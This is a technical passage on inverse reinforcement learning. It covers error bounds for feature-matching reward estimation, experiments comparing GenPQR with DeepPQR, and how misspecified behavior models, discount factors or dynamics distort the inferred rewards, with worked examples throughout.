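If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the observer has fewer numbers to estimate. In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the weights that minimize the min-max objective, the dual of feature matching, after n independent trajectories of T steps. They measure the error with the Hessian H, the objective's matrix of second derivatives at the best weights θ*:

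(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*).

Their Theorem 4.4 bounds this quantity by a constant times d*/n, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension d* measures the variation in the recorded feature totals relative to the curvature of the objective. If transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains the agent's reward, d* = λd.

The theorem requires bounded features and weights, positive curvature in every direction, and enough trajectories. The trajectories don't have to cover every state, and the demonstrator doesn't have to fit the model. If the demonstrator doesn't fit, θ* is the best approximation.

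Earlier results bounded how far the objective lies above its minimum at a rate of 1/√n, and these bounds grew with the square of the horizon. The new rate is 1/n. The excess of the objective is at most (θ̂ − θ*)·e, where θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights and e is the error in the recorded average features, which shrinks as 1/√n. If we know only that the weights are bounded, this product shrinks as 1/√n. But where the objective is curved, a small error in the features can cause only a small error in the weights, so both factors shrink as 1/√n and their product shrinks as 1/n. The weights still converge at a rate of 1/√n, so each additional decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as much data.

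The theorem requires enough trajectories because the argument works only once the estimate is close enough to θ* for the curvature to be roughly constant. In the binary choice at the start of this section, n must be larger than some multiple of 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 5 at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1, so the observer must see the agent make at least a few mistakes. A second version of the theorem drops this requirement but multiplies the bound by a factor that grows as λ falls and is about 400 at λ = 0.1 if the weights lie between −1 and 1.

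Theorem 4.5 gives the matching lower bound. The bound holds even if the observer already knows that the true weights lie in some small neighborhood. When n is large, for any estimator, that neighborhood contains weights for which the error is at least a constant times λd/n with probability at least one half. So with deterministic transitions and a correct reward class, no algorithm can improve on the upper bound by more than logarithmic factors.

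These bounds say less about the reward than they seem to. For the binary choice, H is p(1 − p)/λ, so multiplying it by the variance of the estimated gap gives exactly λ/n at every temperature:

| λ | Variance of the estimated gap | Average squared error over the agent's choices | Squared error in the Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220/n | 0.01/n | 0.1/n |
| 0.4 | 2.3/n | 0.16/n | 0.4/n |
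| 1 | 5.1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| 10 | 401/n | 100/n | 10/n |

The nearly optimal agent is the easiest to learn from according to either of the last two columns, but its reward gap is almost 100 times harder to estimate than the gap at λ = 0.4. The Hessian norm gives little weight to errors that hardly affect behavior. If the squared error in this norm is 0.01, the weights can be off by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 1, but by 10 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. An error in a completely flat direction adds nothing to the norm.

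In a long version of the two-state example, the observer can estimate the sum of the weights much more precisely than either weight alone. The agent starts in A and makes 100 choices without discounting, with λ = 1 and reward weights of 1 on "is in B" and 0 on "goes to B". Every choice except the last affects both features equally, so 99 choices per trajectory give information only about the sum of the weights, and only the last helps separate them. After 100 trajectories, the standard error is 0.023 for the sum but about 0.2 for each weight. The observer can predict the agent's behavior here very well while remaining unsure whether it values being in B or going there.

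The Hessian norm is appropriate for imitation in the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, near θ*, its square divided by λ is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions under the true and estimated weights. But an observer who only wants to imitate could also fit a policy directly, and log-linear policies with d parameters achieve the same d/n rate. Inferring a reward saves data when a few reward weights can describe behavior that would otherwise take many policy parameters. For example, with 100 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted policy has 300 free parameters, while a reward with 5 features has 5.

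### The cost of luck

With random transitions, d* can be much larger than λd, because the recorded features vary by chance as well as through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 makes one choice between an action that leads to B with probability 0.55 and one that leads there with probability 0.45. Landing in B is worth θ, and the true θ is zero, so the agent picks each action half the time. The number of landings in B per trajectory has a variance of 0.25. The Hessian is only 0.05² = 0.0025, because each action shifts the chance of reaching B by 0.05 from its average. So d* is 0.25/0.0025 = 100, compared with 1 in a deterministic environment.

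After 10,000 trajectories, the min-max estimate of θ has a standard error of 2. Maximum likelihood, which uses the agent's choices instead of the states it lands in, has a standard error of 0.2. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can close this gap by first estimating the policy and then computing its expected features, as we saw for linear rewards.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a similar analysis of maximum likelihood would give an effective dimension of d without the extra term for luck. But that precision may be hard to achieve because the likelihood can be non-convex when transitions are random.

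### Experiments with estimated policies

The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* measure the total error in the reward recovered from recorded choices. The simulated environment has states with five continuous coordinates, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and almost entirely deterministic transitions. Each trajectory has ten steps. The agent is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and one action has zero reward in every state, so the anchored target is the true reward. The error therefore comes from estimation, not from a wrong behavior model or anchor.

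The main comparison is with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the anchor's value only from steps where the agent takes the anchor action, while GenPQR learns from all transitions. Both methods used the same AIRL policy estimate, and the averages below are over 100 random repetitions.

| Training trajectories | Anchor's share of the choices | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
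| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large when anchor choices are scarce and shrinks as they become plentiful. In the last row, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions to 40 reduced the number of anchor choices from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error then rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

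GenPQR's accuracy also depends on the policy estimate it uses. With 1,000 trajectories, its squared error was 0.37 with a policy fitted directly to the choices and 0.63 with AIRL's policy, although the two policies differed by only 0.06 in average negative log-likelihood on new data (1.546 versus 1.608). Using log π, the logarithm of AIRL's policy, as the reward gave an error of 3.40. Some of this error would remain even with unlimited data, because log π is a different member of the class from the anchored target.

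In all these runs, the estimated probabilities could not fall below about 0.01. Such a floor keeps the logarithm from diverging but introduces a bias. If an action's true probability is 0.001, raising it to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 2.3, and more data won't remove that error.

The last experiment replaces the anchor with measured outcomes. It uses 20 actions, 2,500 trajectories of behavior without rewards, and a separate sample that records states and noisy rewards but not actions. The observer can estimate the agent's average reward in each state from the second sample, and so can use the agent's own policy as the reference. With 100 trajectories in the second sample, the squared error was 0.452, about the same as the 0.443 that GenPQR achieved with the zero-reward anchor. With 1,000 it fell to 0.234, and with 5,000 to 0.210. Given the true policy and the true average rewards, GenPQR's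 error would have been 0.097, so more than half of the error with 5,000 trajectories came from estimating them.

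## What happens when the assumed behavior model is wrong

An observer who watches for long enough can learn that an agent takes the better of two actions 73.1% of the time. The observer then uses the logit formula to convert that frequency into a difference in reward. Part of what the observer infers about a random agent's reward therefore comes from the assumed noise distribution.

Suppose an agent takes the better action with probability 0.731 in one choice and 0.999 in another. By the logit formula, the log odds are 1 and 6.9, so the reward difference in the second choice is 6.9 times that in the first. If the agent's private shocks follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, the reward differences are proportional to the normal quantiles for the two probabilities, 0.616 and 3.090, and the second is only 5.0 times the first. Six mistakes in the first choice are then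 worse than one in the second, whereas under the logit formula they are not. More data can't settle which is right, because both models fit the two probabilities exactly.

Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive but justify it by the computation it saves, since normally distributed shocks don't give a closed-form formula. That saving isn't evidence that people choose the way the model assumes.

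### Separating the reward from the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming how the agent chooses. They call the process that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Optimal and MCE agents have different planners, and a planner can also include any bias or habit. The observer knows the policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward.

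If we assume nothing about the planner, every reward fits every policy, because for any policy some planner returns it whatever the reward is. Watching the agent in a second environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the planner might ignore the reward in that environment too.

Not knowing whether an agent's reward is R or −R is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on its behalf. A policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. If we add a policy's regret under R to its regret under −R, the policy's own return cancels, leaving the best return under R minus the worst. The policy's regret is therefore at least half of that range under at least one of R and −R. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy a helper follows, its regret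 under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

A planner that ignores the reward seems contrived, so one might try to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. They describe three useless explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

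- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the actions the agent takes and 0 for all others (a relative of the myopic reward log π);
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

Given any correct explanation, a small program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, and another small program can build each of the three useless explanations from that policy. The useless explanations therefore cannot be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

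Simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it gives the same policy and adds very little to the program's length. In the soft Bellman equations, the policy likewise stays the same if r and λ both change sign. In the two-state example, an agent with λ = 1 and a reward of 1 in B goes to B 62.2% of the time. So does an agent with λ = −1 and a reward of −1 in B, which chooses worse actions more often than better ones. Requiring λ to be positive assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

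The last premise is that a reasonable explanation of human behavior is much more complex than the useless ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation therefore contains many judgments that the policy doesn't determine, and a preference for short programs would count against it.

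This premise is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, whereas the claims about useless explanations have proofs. Those proofs depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Small differences in length can also matter, because under the usual simplicity prior, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But there is no reason to expect such differences to favor the true sign of the reward, because a program that minimizes a reward is about as short as one that maximizes it.

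### What the observer can assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They don't conclude that inference is hopeless, because there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming a complete behavior model.

An observer can assume that the planner has a known form with a few unknown biases. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people become more impatient as a reward gets closer. The observer can also start with a flexible planner that is close to noisily rational and adjust it to fit the behavior, or learn the planner from tasks in which the reward is known. Learning from known rewards extends the calibration of λ discussed earlier to the whole planner,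 and it likewise assumes that people plan the same way when they pursue their own goals.

In some settings the reward is easier to know than the planner. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, which assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, Anderson and colleagues could infer players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves, although they also had to restrict the form of those beliefs.

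People can also tell an observer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to these reports too, because speaking is a kind of behavior. The report "I meant to go to A" is evidence about the reward only if people usually mean what they say. This assumption is much weaker than a full model of choice, although even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, and they infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

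### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) study how wrong an observer's assumed behavior model can be. They let f be the assumed model and g the true one. An agent with reward R* follows the policy g(R*), and the observer infers some reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*).

The inferred reward is close enough to R* if it has the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies the same way. For the model f to be robust to g, every reward the observer could infer must be close enough. In addition, f and g must differ, f must be able to produce every policy that g can, and the rewards inferred with f must be close enough when f is correct.

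If f meets this last condition, it is robust to exactly those models g that first change the reward in a harmless way t and then apply f, so that g(R) = f(t(R)). The reason is that an observer who sees f(t(R*)) infers a reward equivalent to t(R*), which is equivalent to R*. This gives the following results:

| Assumed model | True models that leave the optimal policies correct | True models that leave the ranking correct |
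|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that takes all actions with positive probability and the optimal ones most often | Boltzmann-rational at another temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any that acts like an MCE agent with a different reward that has the same optimal policies | MCE at another temperature |

An agent that adds normal shocks to Q* belongs in the middle column of the Boltzmann row. An observer who assumes the logit formula will find the agent's optimal policy but may misjudge the ranking, as in the comparison of six mistakes with one. An MCE agent doesn't belong there, because it may favor a worse action, as in the two-door example.

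The Boltzmann and MCE models divide rewards into the same classes, so each harmless change t gives one tolerated model for each of them, and neither tolerates more models than the other. This makes Skalse and Abate's ranking of the MCE model between the other two in robustness less clear. The Boltzmann model's advantage is that the set of models it tolerates is simple to describe and includes many plausible ways of making mistakes.

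### Small errors with large effects

The same paper proves that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities by either standard, except in environments where actions have no effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although Skalse and Abate had earlier suggested that it would presumably give one.

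The distance between two rewards can be measured by replacing each with the shortest vector that differs from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, scaling both vectors to length 1, and taking half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards holds for all rewards.

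Suppose an agent can go straight to a final state or make a detour. Going straight gives a reward of 0, entering the detour gives 949, and leaving it one step later gives −1,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the detour is worth 949 − 950 = −1, so an agent with λ = 1 takes it 26.9% of the time. Now suppose the observer knows the reward for leaving but thinks γ is 0.96. To explain the behavior, the observer must infer a reward of 959 for entering, since 959 − 960 is also −1. At the true discount factor, this inferred reward makes the detour worth 959 − 950 = 9, so it now looks like the better choice.

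The example works because two huge rewards of opposite sign almost cancel. If the penalty for leaving were at most 10, the same error in γ would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. The observer also does no harm by planning with the same wrong discount factor, because the detour is then worth −1 again. More generally, if an observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent infers a reward with the wrong γ or the wrong dynamics and then optimizes it under the same wrong assumptions, the resulting actions are still the ones the agent takes most often, which are the optimal ones. The inferred reward can lead to suboptimal actions when someone uses it with the correct γ or dynamics, or in a new environment.

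Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong dynamics with a slippery grid, where the action "right" moves the agent straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behavior. Without slipping, the reward for "right" is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. Writing rewards as r(s,a) rules out this example, but shaping terms still depend on the dynamics. In the two-state example, a potential of 1,000 in B changes the reward for "go to B" by 5 more if the action always succeeds than if it fails 1% of the time.

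An agent acts on the transition probabilities it believes in, so its false beliefs about them cause the same kind of error even if the observer knows the environment perfectly. The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that this mistake can be catastrophic.

Small errors in the policy itself are also a problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to them only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies. No continuous model has this property, and the Boltzmann and MCE models are both continuous. In the two-state example with λ = 1, let the reward be 0.995 in A and 1.005 in B. The agent goes to B with probability 0.50125. If we swap the two values, the probability is 0.49875. The two policies differ by only 0.0025, but the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, so the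 distance between the reward functions is 1. An observer would need to see 160,000 choices in a state just to reduce the standard error to 0.00125, the amount by which each probability differs from one half.

If we put upper and lower limits on the length of what remains of the reward vector after removing shaping, a sufficiently small error in the policy causes only a small error in the reward. The theorem doesn't cover this restriction. Fixing the length of the whole vector doesn't help, since both rewards here have length 2, nearly all of which comes from the constant. The restriction assumes that the agent isn't almost indifferent. When it is, as here, it loses at most 0.01 by following the wrong reward.

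These results are about the worst case over a set of rewards. Restricting that set can remove the counterexamples, but the actual reward must satisfy the restriction. For instance, if the observer knows that only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

### How people choose

People's mistakes are often systematic, but the logit formula treats them as independent. An observer who uses the formula and sees the same mistake repeatedly will therefore start to explain it with a different reward. In the two-state example with λ = 1, an agent that prefers B stays in A ten times in a row with probability 0.378¹⁰, or about 1 in 17,000. If the observer instead assumes that each person has their own fixed probability of staying, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the same sequence has probability 1/11.

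*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) builds on this idea with a model that puts a probability distribution over whole policies and updates it with Bayes' rule as a person acts within an episode, so one choice carries information about the next. The model predicted human behavior about as well as models trained by imitation, and worked equally well when an AI system used it to collaborate with a person, with far less human data. These results support the claim that people's deviations persist over time. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because predicting a habit doesn't show whether the person likes its results.

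A systematic bias can help the observer infer the reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people in three environments and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. In all three, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better reward inference than perfect rationality. They also proved that some irrational behavior can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behavior, measured by its mutual information with the reward.

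Suppose a person can have a snack now or a meal worth 10 one step later, and the snack is worth somewhere between 0 and 5. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9, so a rational person always waits and reveals nothing more about the snack. A short-sighted person with γ = 0.3 values waiting at 3 and takes the snack if it is worth more than that. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can tell from this choice whether the snack is worth more than 3. If the person takes the snack, an observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 would have to conclude that it is worth more than 9, which is outside the possible range.

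The human-data studies that Rawat and Rust review mostly measure whether an inferred reward is useful. The Google Maps study fitted a reward with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. Rawat and Rust report that the taxi model of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes. Predicting the most likely route accurately shows that a model ranks routes well, but doesn't test whether the probabilities of worse routes fall off as the logit formula requires.

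Lee and colleagues studied readers who decide, episode by episode, whether to continue a serialized story. They used neural networks to represent the text of the chapters and allowed readers to differ in ways the data don't record. To identify the reward, they assumed that quitting gives a reader zero reward. They then used the inferred rewards to predict the effects of different prices, and concluded that publishers should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free. Readers' responses to such prices would test the model better than its fit to past choices does.

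Skalse and Abate also cite Orsini and colleagues, who found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Some difference is expected because the models are approximations, and a detectable difference could still be too small to matter for a given purpose.

### What demonstrations can test

A perfect fit to one policy is not evidence for the behavior model, because with unrestricted rewards the Boltzmann and MCE models can both fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. Such a policy could come from an agent whose utility shocks are normally distributed, or from one that acts out of habit and has no goals.

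Some assumptions can be tested without restricting the reward. In all the infinite-horizon models, an agent's choice depends only on its current state. If someone who has just entered state A from state B behaves differently from someone who was already in A, the observer has left something out, which could be a habit, a memory that belongs in the state, or a difference between people whose data the observer has pooled.

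Luce's axiom, that a third option doesn't affect the odds between two others, is also testable when no further choices follow. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The logit formula predicts that the commuter will now choose each option a third of the time. A commuter who only cares about car versus bus would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The log odds of the car against the red bus would rise from 0 to 0.69, and under the formula no single reward function can produce both values.

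Other tests, like the one for state-only rewards, restrict the reward. If such a test fails, at least one of the restriction and the behavior model is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. An observer who watches the same agent in two environments doesn't need to restrict how the reward depends on states and actions, as long as the reward and λ stay the same. If the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 numbers are left to check the behavior model.

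The two-state example allows one such check. The log odds of going to B include the same future value, γ[V(B) − V(A)], in both states. Subtracting the log odds in A from those in B cancels this term and leaves only immediate rewards. An experimenter could have people play two versions of a game with this structure, one that ends after each step with probability 0.5 and one that ends with probability 0.1. The difference in log odds between the states should be the same in both versions, however much the players themselves discount the future.

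Boltzmann-rational and MCE agents both pass this test, so telling them apart requires more knowledge about the reward. The two-door example could distinguish them if the experimenter sets the payments. The experimenter can then infer λ from the choice behind the left door. If λ is 1, one model predicts that people will pick the right door 50% of the time, and the other predicts 59.4%. With about 110 choices, these predictions are two standard errors apart.
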